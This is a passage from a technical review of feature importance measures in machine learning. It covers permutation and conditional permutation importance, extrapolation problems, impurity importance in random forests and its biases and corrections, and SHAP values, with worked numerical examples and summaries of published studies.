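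2. For each out-of-bag case, average the outcomes of the training cases that reach the same set of leaves.
3. Average these predictions over all trees for which the case is out-of-bag.
4. Subtract the forest's ordinary out-of-bag error from the error of the new predictions, and divide by the variance of Y.

The new predictions approximate the best predictor without Xⱼ, so for X1 in the running example the result approaches 0.32, its importance on the R-squared scale. The method requires no new trees. Bénard and colleagues calculate that its computing time does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas the time to refit a forest without each input in turn grows with the square of that number. The method works only for tree ensembles. Its guarantee assumes that the trees approach the best predictor as the data grow, that the inputs are bounded, and that every combination of their values can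 occur.

### Conditional permutation and the factor of two

Another way to remove the effect of correlation is conditional permutation importance, which draws the new value of Xⱼ from its distribution among cases with the same values of the other inputs. Strobl and colleagues introduced it for forests by shuffling Xⱼ only within groups of cases defined by a tree's splits on the other inputs.

With the best predictor and squared error, its relation to intrinsic importance is exact. Within each group of cases, the old and new predictions are now independent draws from the same distribution. They have the same mean, so the shift is zero, and the same variance, so the two remaining terms are equal. Hence

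conditional permutation importance = 2 × E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)] = 2ψⱼ

where ψⱼ is the intrinsic importance of Xⱼ in squared-error units. In the running example this gives 1.28 for X1, the increase in error that Sobol-CPI halves to get 0.64, and 0 for X2.

The factor of two is specific to squared error. Suppose the only input is a fair coin and Y equals the coin. Under squared error, the intrinsic importance is 0.25 and the permutation importance is 0.5. Under accuracy, both importances are 0.5, because the best predictor is always right with the coin and right half the time when the coin is either removed or shuffled.

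### Predictions far from the data

The limits above use the value of μ at the shuffled inputs. A fitted model also has to predict at those inputs, but its training data may contain nothing similar. Hooker and colleagues give the example of shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex, which produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Less extreme correlations have a similar effect. If X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3 percent of cases. Shuffling one of them raises this to about 34 percent.

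The consequences depend on how the model extrapolates. A correctly specified linear regression is safe because its formula is as good far from the data as near them. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. Suppose Y depends only on X1, and shuffling produces a case with a large X1 and a small X2. Its leaf may contain training cases where both inputs are large or ones where both are small. This varies between trees, so the forest's average prediction depends on X2. Hooker and colleagues show this with 200 cases, a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs and very little noise. Within the region the training data cover, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on X1, but outside it they also change with X2, which therefore gains importance. Neural networks trained on such data disagree more with one another the farther a case is from the training data.

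Hooker and colleagues' main experiment uses ten inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. X1 to X5 have a coefficient of 1, and X6 to X10 have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only X1 and X2 are related, with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. For each setting, they generated 50 data sets of 2,000 cases and ranked the inputs by permutation importance in a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression.

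With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked X1 and X2 above X9 too, which has a larger coefficient of 1.2. The linear regression kept the correct order. In a second experiment, X1 and X2 had coefficients of 0.8, so their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important. With a high correlation, their measured average rank fell as the sample size grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, but never below 5.

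Extrapolation explains only part of this. Hooker and colleagues add that when X1 and X2 move together, their combined effect on Y is stronger than that of two independent inputs. The trees therefore split on them more often, which raises the importance of both.

The benchmark here is the permutation importance of the true function, which ignores correlation by design. The gap is wider if the benchmark is intrinsic importance. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, computed twice the intrinsic importance for the same design. For X1 and X2, this value drops from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation parameter rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts them below X7, whose coefficient is half as large.

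### Relearning and conditioning

Hooker and colleagues recommend avoiding shuffled inputs that the model has not been trained on. To do this, one can draw the new values conditionally, refit the model, or do both. Each option requires at least one more model, either for the outcome or for the input. The table gives each method's limiting value for X1 in the running example; the limiting value for X2 is always 0.

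| Method | Values of Xⱼ | Refit? | Limit for X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffled | No | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | Drawn to match the other inputs | No | 1.28 |
| Leave out and relearn (LOCO) | None | Yes | 0.64 |
| Permute and relearn | Shuffled before refitting | Yes | 0.64 |
| Condition and relearn | Drawn to match the other inputs, before refitting | Yes | 0.64 |

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, contains a theorem that gives twice the last value, 1.28, for both methods that replace the input before refitting. This appears to be an error. The replaced column adds no information beyond the other inputs, so a refitted regression gives it a coefficient near zero and predicts almost exactly as if the column were absent. Consistent with this, the later version states that all the relearning methods have the same target.

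In simulations with 200 cases, the alternatives broadly agreed on the order of the inputs, and all of them gave X1 and X2 less importance when the two were correlated. Hooker and Mentch also trained a random forest on 14 inputs to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important by the out-of-bag permutation score but quite unimportant when they permuted it and retrained the forest. They warn that selecting inputs by the permutation score might have kept temperature instead of the year.

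Relearning can also mislead. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Mentch and Zhou in which adding a column of pure noise improved a model's predictions when the outcome was hard to predict. They therefore consider conditioning and relearning together the best standard, though this combination also requires the most computation.

### A diagnostic for forests

An analyst may prefer to find out whether shuffling is a problem before paying for an alternative. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for this. It measures how far a shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction:

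1. Add a baseline input of pure noise, independent of everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle Xⱼ. For each case, compute the average distance to the training cases that share a leaf with it, over all trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline.
4. Compare the two distances case by case. To get a p-value, swap the labels "Xⱼ" and "baseline" at random within each pair many times and see how often the average difference is as extreme as the observed one.

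A small p-value means that shuffling Xⱼ moves cases unusually far from the training data. In a simulation with 500 cases and eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for these two and mostly above 0.5 for the rest. The test also flagged two inputs that were uncorrelated but dependent, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were ambiguous, with most p-values between about 0.3 and 0.8.

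Foote and Krizanc judge the test by whether it flags inputs whose permutation importance far exceeds their conditional permutation importance. But that gap does not measure extrapolation error alone. For their two correlated inputs, each with a coefficient and variance of 1, the true function has a permutation importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0.875, so even a perfect model would have a large gap. A small p-value is a reason to doubt the forest's predictions on the shuffled cases, but it does not measure how wrong they are.

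The test also weakens as inputs are added, because in many dimensions all distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc found this with up to 250 inputs and at most 150 cases, with every distance measure they used. They suggest first combining the inputs into a few groups, but the importance scores are then for the groups instead of each input.

### Restricted permutations

Conditional permutation does not always keep new cases close to the data. In the version by Fisher and colleagues, as in Sobol-CPI, each new value is a regression's prediction plus a shuffled residual. Borgonovo and colleagues show that with two uniform inputs and a correlation of 0.95, some new values fall outside the inputs' range of 0 to 1. Residuals should be smaller near the ends of the range than in the middle, but shuffling can add a large residual from the middle to a prediction near an end.

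To solve this, they convert every input to a normal scale by its ranks, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the result back. The new values always stay within the observed range. If the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion (a Gaussian copula), the new values also have the correct relation to the other inputs. A variant replaces the shuffled residuals with knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations.

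Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input experiment with 2,000 cases. With ordinary shuffling, the forest overstated the importance of X1 and X2 relative to the independent case. The linear regression and the neural network did not, although the network in the original study had. The forest was also the least accurate model, with an R-squared of 0.85 compared with about 0.99 for the other two. With restricted shuffling, the linear regression and the network came close to the correct value of about 0.033, and the forest's results varied more.

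Their most striking example is a linear regression with all pairwise interactions, fitted to house values in Boston. It predicted well, with a test R-squared of about 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. With the rank-based method, the increase was 0.72. Extrapolation can therefore be a problem for linear models with interactions as well as for forests and networks, because products of inputs can become huge for combinations that never occur. The random forest was much less affected on the same data.

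The knockoff variant still gave the zoning input an importance of 54. In theory, the two restricted methods have the same limit when the inputs follow a Gaussian copula and the model predicts perfectly. Their results here differ by a factor of 75, which suggests that these conditions fail badly, and the figure of 0.72 should not be taken as the true conditional importance.

### Is ignoring correlation a fault?

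In *One Permutation Is All You Need*, Dorador (2025) considers much of this criticism undeserved. If the question is how strongly one fitted model relies on an input, it does not matter whether another model could use other inputs instead. Ignoring the correlation is then "not a bug, but a feature". This is right for an auditor who wants to know what a formula does with X2, but it does not remove the problem of extrapolation. Two models can make identical predictions for every real applicant and still get different permutation importances because their predictions differ for impossible applicants.

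Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, accept the objection to extrapolation but also reject conditional permutation, because it gives correlated inputs too little credit for their effect on the predictions. They instead add up the effects of small changes in Xⱼ along paths that stay near the data. When the effect of Xⱼ does not depend on the other inputs, the result is the variance of that effect, so X1 in the running example would score 1 at any correlation. Zhu and Apley state that they want to interpret a given function, so their objection to conditional permutation does not apply to intrinsic importance.

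### What a score of zero means

Analysts often use permutation importance to decide which inputs to discard, so they need to know what a value of zero implies. Ewald and colleagues connect permutation importance with marginal association, which is whether Xⱼ and Y are related when the other inputs are ignored. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that, for the best predictor, permutation importance is zero exactly when Xⱼ does not help predict Y once the other inputs are known.

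Ewald and colleagues, as their critics report the result, show that a nonzero score implies that Xⱼ and Y are associated, provided that Xⱼ is independent of the other inputs among cases with the same outcome. A score of zero implies that they are not associated if, in addition, Xⱼ is independent of the other inputs overall and the loss is cross-entropy. These conditions are strong, and the correlated inputs of the running example violate them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that when all the conditions for the zero-score result hold, a score of zero implies that Xⱼ adds no information about Y given the other inputs. This special case therefore cannot show that permutation importance measures marginal rather than conditional association.

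A feature's permutation importance can differ from its association with Y. The proxy X2 is associated with Y, but its permutation importance is 0 because the best predictor doesn't use it. In the earlier coin example, the two coins together determine Y, though each alone is unrelated to it. Shuffling one coin, X1, makes the best predictor wrong half the time, so X1's permutation importance under squared error is 0.5.

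The three-term formula shows why Reyero Lobo and colleagues' claim holds in one direction. None of the terms can be negative, and one is intrinsic importance, so if permutation importance is zero, intrinsic importance is zero too. Under their assumption of independent noise or a yes-or-no outcome, zero intrinsic importance implies conditional independence.

The other direction requires more than they state. Suppose an outcome depends only on pregnancy, and the population contains no pregnant men. A predictor that uses only pregnancy is best, but one that differs from it only for pregnant men is equally good in this population. Shuffling sex creates pregnant men, which changes the second predictor's predictions but not the first's. The permutation importance of sex therefore depends on which best predictor is used, even though sex adds nothing to the prediction. The problem disappears if every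 combination of input values can occur, as in the running example and under the conditions of Bénard and colleagues.

The claim can fail in both directions for a fitted model. The analyst's formula gives the useless proxy X2 a score of 0.108 on new cases, and a linear model gives the useful input X1 a score of zero when Y is X1² plus noise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues address only the first failure, by assuming that replacing a useless input changes the model's predictions less and less as the data grow. They argue that a model can always lower its expected error by no longer using such an input, so a learner that approaches the lowest possible error should stop using it.

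That argument applies to cases drawn from the population, but permutation importance also depends on predictions for shuffled cases. Reyero Lobo and colleagues answer that extrapolation does no harm if the model ignores the input. However, a model that ignores an input near the data may still use it far from the data. Hooker and colleagues' forest nearly ignored X2 in the region containing the data but still used it outside that region.

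The experiments by Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more reassuring. With 5,000 cases, ten normal inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring inputs, gradient boosting gave a useless input a permutation importance of about zero. They report similar results for other learners and for stronger correlations. In data on bicycle rentals, the year also scored about zero, and they argue that it is unimportant. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows the year's true importance, and Hooker and Mentch had named it as an input that a screen might wrongly drop. The two analyses may differ in their outcomes and inputs. As a better check, Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial useless input to the same data, and it also scored about zero.

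The estimate will rarely be exactly zero even when the population value is zero, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance. They cite work by Chamma and colleagues in which a t-test produced too many false positives when the inputs were highly correlated. Conditional permutation is easier to test because the Wilcoxon test described for Sobol-CPI also applies to it.

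## Impurity importance in random forests

Unlike permutation importance, impurity importance applies only to tree-based models. The software adds it up while growing the forest, so it takes almost no extra computing time. It is also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI) or, for classification, Gini importance.

### Growing a tree and scoring its splits

A regression tree begins with all the training cases in one group, called a node. The algorithm tries every input and every cut point, such as "blood pressure below 140", and makes the split that most reduces the variance of Y:

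decrease = Var(node) − share on the left × Var(left) − share on the right × Var(right)

It then splits each of the two new nodes in the same way, and stops when a node has too few cases or all its outcomes are equal. These final nodes are the leaves, and the average outcome in each leaf is the tree's prediction for cases that reach it. For a yes-or-no outcome with a share p of yes cases, the variance is p(1 − p). This is half the Gini index, the usual measure of class mixing, so both lead to the same splits.

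The impurity importance of Xⱼ in one tree is the sum of the impurity decreases from all splits on Xⱼ, each multiplied by the share of training cases that reach the node. A forest's impurity importance is the average over its trees.

Take eight cases in which X1 determines Y and X2 is a proxy that agrees with X1 six times:

| X1 | X2 | Y | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
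| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The variance of Y is 4. A tree that can use either input splits on X1 and then stops, because Y has no variance in either half. The importance of X1 is 4 and that of X2 is 0.

A random forest varies its trees by fitting each one to a random sample of the cases and considering only K randomly drawn inputs at each node. Suppose K is 1 and the first draw is X2. The cases with X2 = 0 have the outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 4, which have a variance of 3. The other half of the cases also has a variance of 3, so the split on X2 lowers the variance from 4 to 3. Splitting each half on X1 then removes the remaining variance. Each half contains half of the cases, so X1 gets an importance of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.

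| Tree | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| First split on X1 | 4 | 0 |
| First split on X2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The importances in both trees add up to 4. Scornet (2020) shows in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that the importances in any tree add up to its R-squared on the training data times the variance of Y. Each input's share of that total depends on the order of the splits.

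### Totally randomised trees and Shapley weights

Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, worked out what the average over trees converges to when the order is completely random. In their setting, all inputs and the outcome are categorical, and a split creates one branch for every value of the input. Each node draws its input at random from those not yet used on the same branch, and the tree grows until it has used them all. The numbers of cases and trees are unlimited. With entropy as the impurity, the importance of Xⱼ among p inputs is

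Σ [k! (p − k − 1)! / p!] × I(Y; Xⱼ | B)

The sum runs over all subsets B of the other inputs, including the empty one, and k is the number of inputs in B.

A split on Xⱼ lowers the entropy by the information that Xⱼ adds to the inputs already used. The weight for B is the probability that those inputs are exactly B. Along any branch, all p! orders of the inputs are equally likely, and k!(p − k − 1)! of them put the k members of B first, then Xⱼ, then the other p − k − 1 inputs. The weight is therefore k!(p − k − 1)!/p!, which Louppe and colleagues write as 1/C(p, k) × 1/(p − k), where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of p.

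Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, recognised these as Shapley weights, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff of a set of inputs is its mutual information with Y. The importances therefore add up to the information that all the inputs together give about Y. An input scores zero only if it adds nothing to any subset of the others, so a proxy gets a positive score. Each subset size has the same total weight, 1/p, where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the term that conditions on all the others, which is intrinsic importance under cross-entropy, therefore has a weight of only one tenth.

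Louppe and colleagues show that the formula also holds with variance as the impurity. Each term is then the drop in the lowest achievable mean squared error when Xⱼ is added to the inputs in B. The result can be applied to the running example by dividing X1 and X2 into many narrow intervals. X1 lowers the error by 1 when it comes first and by 0.64 when it comes after X2, for an average of 0.82. X2 lowers it by 0.36 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes after X1, for an average of 0.18. These averages are the population Shapley importance of the two inputs, which is the average gain in best achievable predictive power over all orders of adding them.

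### Competition between inputs

Ordinary forests usually set K above 1, so inputs compete for each split. In the running example with K = 2, X2 never wins in the population. Consider any node and any way of dividing its cases into two parts of given sizes. A cut on X1 separates the average values of X1 in the two parts as far as possible, and the best prediction of Y is X1 itself, so no cut on X2 can lower the variance as much. X1 then receives all the explained variance:

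| Measure, in squared-error units | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic importance | 0.64 | 0 |
| Impurity importance, totally randomised trees | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Impurity importance, trees free to split on either input | 1 | 0 |

Louppe and colleagues call this effect masking. They demonstrate it on a display that shows the digits 0 to 9 with seven lights, where the task is to identify the digit from the lights. The importances always add up to 3.32 bits, the information needed to pick one digit out of ten. As K rises from 1 to 7, the importance of the lower left light grows from 0.66 to 0.84, and that of the lower right light falls from 0.22 to 0.12. The ranking also changes, with the middle light slightly more important than the upper right light when K is 1 but less important when K is 7.

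With K fixed, adding a useless input can change the scores of the others. If the running example gains one and K stays at 2, a third of the draws leave out X1. Some early splits then use X2 instead, which raises its importance even though its relation to Y has not changed.

Sutera and colleagues list which Shapley properties still hold when K exceeds 1. The scores still add up to the total information, and an input that is useless in every subset still scores zero. However, two inputs that contribute equally to every subset can now receive different scores. An input can also score zero without being useless in every subset, as with X2, but one that adds information once all the others are known always scores above zero. In this categorical setting with unlimited data, a score of zero therefore implies zero intrinsic importance under cross-entropy.

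Louppe and colleagues still consider it sensible to let inputs compete for splits when data are limited. A few hundred cases are too few to estimate every term of the formula, so a forest works better when it splits on promising inputs.

### Independent inputs and additive effects

Scornet studied trees closer to those in ordinary forests, with continuous inputs and the best two-way split at each node. Suppose the inputs are independent and do not interact, so that Y = m₁(X1) + m₂(X2) + … + noise. If the trees stop at a fixed, sufficiently large depth while the number of cases grows, the importance of Xⱼ approaches Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)). For the outcome 2 × X1 + X2 + noise, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, this variance is 1/3 for X1 and 1/12 for X2.

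The order of the splits does not matter here, because a split on one input leaves the variance of the other terms unchanged. So one tree is enough in principle, and averaging over many only reduces random error. The limit also equals the intrinsic importance of Xⱼ in squared-error units, which is half its permutation importance.

### Interactions and correlation

The order of splits matters again when features interact. Let Y be 4 × X1 × X2 plus noise, with independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. A first split on X1 lowers the variance by 0.25, and splitting both halves on X2 then lowers it by another 0.31. A tree that starts with X2 ends up with the same four groups, but X1 now receives the larger amount. The two trees are equally good and X1 and X2 have identical roles in the formula, so the difference in importance comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of which input to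 split on first.

A forest that treats both inputs alike gives each half of the explained variance, or 0.39. Each input's intrinsic importance is 0.44, because removing either one also removes the interaction. The earlier example with two coins is more extreme, because the first split explains none of the variance and the second explains all of it. A single tree therefore gives all the importance to the coin it splits on second.

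Correlation can make an input's importance differ far more between single trees. In another of Scornet's examples, both inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.5 in half of the population and uniform between 0.5 and 1 in the other half. They are independent within each half, but their overall correlation is 0.75. The outcome includes X1 + X2. A first split at 0.5 on either input lowers the variance by 0.25, and later splits lower it by a total of about 0.02 for each input. The importance of X1 is therefore 0.27 in a tree that splits first on X1 and 0.02 in a tree that splits first on X2. Its intrinsic importance is 0.02, since X2 already determines which half a case belongs to.

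Scornet also shows that an independent third input needs a coefficient more than twice as large as those of the two positively correlated inputs to be chosen for the first split. Hooker and colleagues noted the same preference for positively correlated inputs in their forests. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Scornet concludes that analysts should average importance over many shallow trees whenever inputs interact or are correlated. Averaging removes the arbitrary differences between trees, but the average still depends on K.

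### Inputs with many values

All these limits assume unlimited data. In real samples, an input with more candidate splits has more chances to look useful by luck, because the algorithm picks the best split it finds. An unordered input with two categories allows one split, one with four allows seven, and one with ten allows 511.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated the problem in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using 120 cases and five inputs. X1 was continuous, and X2 to X5 had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, the outcome was a fair coin flip, so no input was useful. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was still much higher for the continuous input and the inputs with many categories. In the second experiment, the probability of a yes was 0.3 or 0.7, depending on X2. The Gini importance of X2 rose only slightly and stayed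 below that of the useless inputs with many values.

The inputs with many categories also made out-of-bag permutation importance less reliable. Its average was close to zero for useless inputs, but it varied most for those with the most categories. When the two probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, the unscaled score ranked X2 first in 19 percent of runs, no better than picking one of the five inputs at random.

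Strobl and colleagues recommended cforest, a random forest that selects the input for each split by a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. They also drew cases without replacement, because repeated cases exaggerate chance associations, especially for inputs with many categories. With these changes, permutation importance ranked X2 first in 37 percent of runs at the weakest dependence and in 99 percent at the strongest, where the figure for the ordinary forest was 93 percent. At the strongest dependence, the prediction error rate also fell from 40 to 34 percent, and the best possible rate was 30 percent.

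### Noise in deep trees

The second bias arises because impurity importance scores each split on the same data that the algorithm used to choose it. A split never raises the training variance, so even a split on pure noise adds some importance. If a tree grows until every leaf contains one case, its training error is zero, and the importances add up to the whole variance of Y. Scornet points out that this total includes the noise variance no matter how many cases there are, and warns against computing the measure from fully grown trees.

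In the running example, the importances in such trees add up to 2 instead of 1. The tree splits on X1 at first. Once a node covers only a narrow range of X1, mostly noise remains, and splits on either input fit it about equally well. X2 should therefore receive roughly half of the noise variance. This would give X1 an importance of about 1.5 and the proxy X2 about 0.5, even with unlimited data and both inputs available at every split.

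Impurity importance also favours inputs with many values when the outcome is noisy. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) analyse the outcome Y = X + Z + noise, where X is standard normal, Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. X and Z contribute equally to Y, but a branch can split on Z only once. After that, it can fit the noise only by splitting on X, so X gets two thirds of the total importance and Z one third.

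Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, bound the total importance that useless inputs receive. On average, even in the worst possible tree, it is at most

C × d × log(n × p) / m

where d is the depth of the tree, m the smallest number of cases in a leaf, n the number of cases, p the number of inputs and C a constant. Larger leaves therefore reduce the bias roughly in proportion to their size, while extra inputs increase it only slowly. The bound assumes that the useless inputs are independent of the useful ones, so it does not cover proxies.

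### Scoring splits on other cases

Li and colleagues corrected the bias by rewriting the measure. Each split on Xⱼ moves a case's prediction from the average of one node to the average of the next. If fⱼ is the sum of these changes along a case's path, the impurity importance of Xⱼ in a tree is the average of fⱼ × Y over the tree's training cases. In the second tree of the hand calculation, the split on X2 changes the prediction from 2 to 1 if X2 is 0 and from 2 to 3 if X2 is 1. Multiplying each case's change by its Y and adding the results gives 8 over the eight cases, so the average is 1, as before.

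Their corrected measure, MDI-oob, averages the same product over the tree's out-of-bag cases. For a useless input, fⱼ reflects chance patterns in the training data that are unrelated to the outcomes of new cases, so positive and negative products tend to cancel. Recomputing the variance decreases on the out-of-bag cases works less well, because a recomputed decrease still cannot be negative.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 independent inputs, each with between 2 and 51 distinct values. The five useful inputs were among the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. A second test used measurements of 80 molecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome, with simulated outcomes. The table gives the probability that a useful input ranks above a useless one for yes-or-no outcomes; random ranking would score 0.5. UFI is a similar out-of-bag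 correction from *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019).

| Measure | Simulated, leaves of 1 | Simulated, leaves of 100 | Genome, leaves of 1 | Genome, leaves of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Recomputed decreases | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

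When each leaf held one case, ordinary impurity importance ranked the simulated inputs almost in reverse, scoring 0.09 for numerical outcomes. Li and colleagues report that MDI-oob was best in every simulated setting, but with deep trees and numerical outcomes UFI scored slightly higher, 0.54 to 0.52. Both barely beat random ranking there because the noise variance was 100 times the signal variance. In the genome test, they shuffled the useless inputs, which removed their correlation with the useful ones. The test therefore shows that the method handles noise, but it doesn't show how the method treats useless inputs that are correlated with useful ones.

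### Other corrections

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) had already proposed a fast correction that removes the advantage of inputs with many categories. The correction builds on the idea of adding artificial useless inputs to measure how much importance they receive by chance. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it scored 0.56 on the simulated data with deep trees, well above ordinary impurity importance but below the two out-of-bag measures.

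*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) shows that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression on variables that encode its splits. The impurity importance of Xⱼ corresponds to the training R-squared of this regression using only the coefficients for splits on Xⱼ. The paper's measure, MDI+, penalises large coefficients, adds the original inputs as linear terms, and scores the predictions on held-out cases. In simulations, MDI+ often identified useful inputs more than 10 percent better than the closest competitor.

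Li and Melikechi change the data instead of the algorithm, adding a tiny random number to every categorical value so that all inputs have equally many possible splits. On data with 200 cases, linear effects and 50 independent inputs, half of them continuous and half yes-or-no, this raised the ranking score of a random forest from 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for both UFI and cforest. In data on 306 patients with bladder cancer, the method raised the median rank of cancer stage, a known predictor of survival, from 36th to first among 425 inputs.

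Adding random numbers corrects the ranking but not the size of the scores. In the example with X and Z, each input now receives half of the total, as it should. But the total is still 3, the full variance of Y, so each input scores 1.5 instead of 1, its share of the explained variance. To get a population value, an analyst also has to stop the trees early or score the splits on cases not used to grow the trees.

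These methods correct for noise and for the number of values a feature takes, but not for the effect of correlation between features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) addresses that effect by reweighting the cases at each node before the algorithm compares splits, then computes importance scores from the weighted decreases in impurity.

### When impurity importance estimates a population quantity

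Impurity importance estimates intrinsic importance in squared-error units if the inputs are independent, their effects add up without interactions, and the trees have large leaves. Scornet proves a similar result for groups under weaker assumptions. If a group of inputs is independent of all the others and does not interact with them, and the trees can approximate the best predictor, then the importances inside the group add up to the variance of the group's joint effect, which is the group's intrinsic importance. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, X1 and X2 together score 0.29 in every tree, although their separate scores differ by a factor of 13.

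Totally randomised trees can estimate population Shapley importance even when inputs interact or are correlated. In *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, Louppe (2018) defends impurity importance on these grounds, arguing that it is provably unbiased if the trees choose their inputs at random and stop before they split on noise. The proof requires one branch for each value of an input, but scikit-learn makes two-way splits, which are equivalent only for yes-or-no inputs. When inputs have more values, a tree can split on X1, then X2, then X1 again, and Sutera and colleagues note that the result is no longer the same quantity.

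An ordinary forest with correlated inputs meets neither set of conditions. If its trees have large leaves and predict well, the sum of its importances still estimates the explained variance, but how that sum is divided among correlated inputs depends on K and on which other inputs the analyst included.

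## SHAP and the fitted model

Permutation and impurity importance summarise a model over many cases, whereas SHAP starts from a single prediction. If a bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default 10 percentage points above the average, SHAP divides those 10 points among the applicant's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

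### The Shapley value

Suppose Ann and Ben sell cakes. Alone, Ann would earn 60 and Ben 20, but together they earn 100. If Ann comes first, she brings in 60 and Ben adds 40. If Ben comes first, he brings in 20 and Ann adds 80. Each person's Shapley value is their average contribution over the two orders, which is 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben.

For a game with p players, write v(S) for the payoff of a group S. The Shapley value of player j is

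φⱼ = Σ [k! (p − k − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain j, including the empty group, and k is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what j adds to S. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j in a random order, as in the formula for totally randomised trees.

Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1950s that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

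- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the whole group minus the payoff of the empty group. Ann's 70 and Ben's 30 make 100.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if Ann and Ben also sell cakes on Sunday, their shares of the weekend's earnings are the sums of their shares for the two days.

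The axioms apply to any payoff, so someone still has to choose one.

### Turning a prediction into a payoff

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The payoff of a set S is the prediction that the fitted model f would make for one case if only the inputs in S were known. This is the average prediction when no inputs are known, and f(x), the actual prediction for a case with input values x, when all of them are. By the efficiency axiom, the SHAP values of a case add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.

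A fitted model usually cannot make a prediction with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in and average over the possible values. There are two common ways to do this:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]

Here xₛ stands for the known values and X₋ₛ for the missing inputs. The marginal version draws the missing inputs from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are. The conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but then assume independent inputs to simplify the calculation, which leads to the marginal version.

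They differ in the running example. The table gives the payoffs for the best predictor, X1, when a case has the values x1 and x2.

| Known inputs | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | x1 | x1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.6 × x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

In the marginal version, X1 adds x1 in either order and X2 adds nothing, so their SHAP values are x1 and 0. In the conditional version, X2 adds 0.6 × x2 if it comes first, because it helps predict X1, and nothing if it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.3 × x2, which leaves x1 − 0.3 × x2 for X1. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 2, X1 gets 0.4 and X2, the proxy, gets 0.6, even though the model computes the prediction from X1 alone.

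Analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values for each input over many cases to get one score per input. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) plots this average as a bar chart of global importance. For a normally distributed SHAP value with mean 0, the average is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. The next table adds the analyst's formula, 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2.

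| Function | Version | Mean absolute SHAP, X1 | Mean absolute SHAP, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
| X1 | Conditional | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2 | Marginal | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2 | Conditional | 0.55 | 0.37 |

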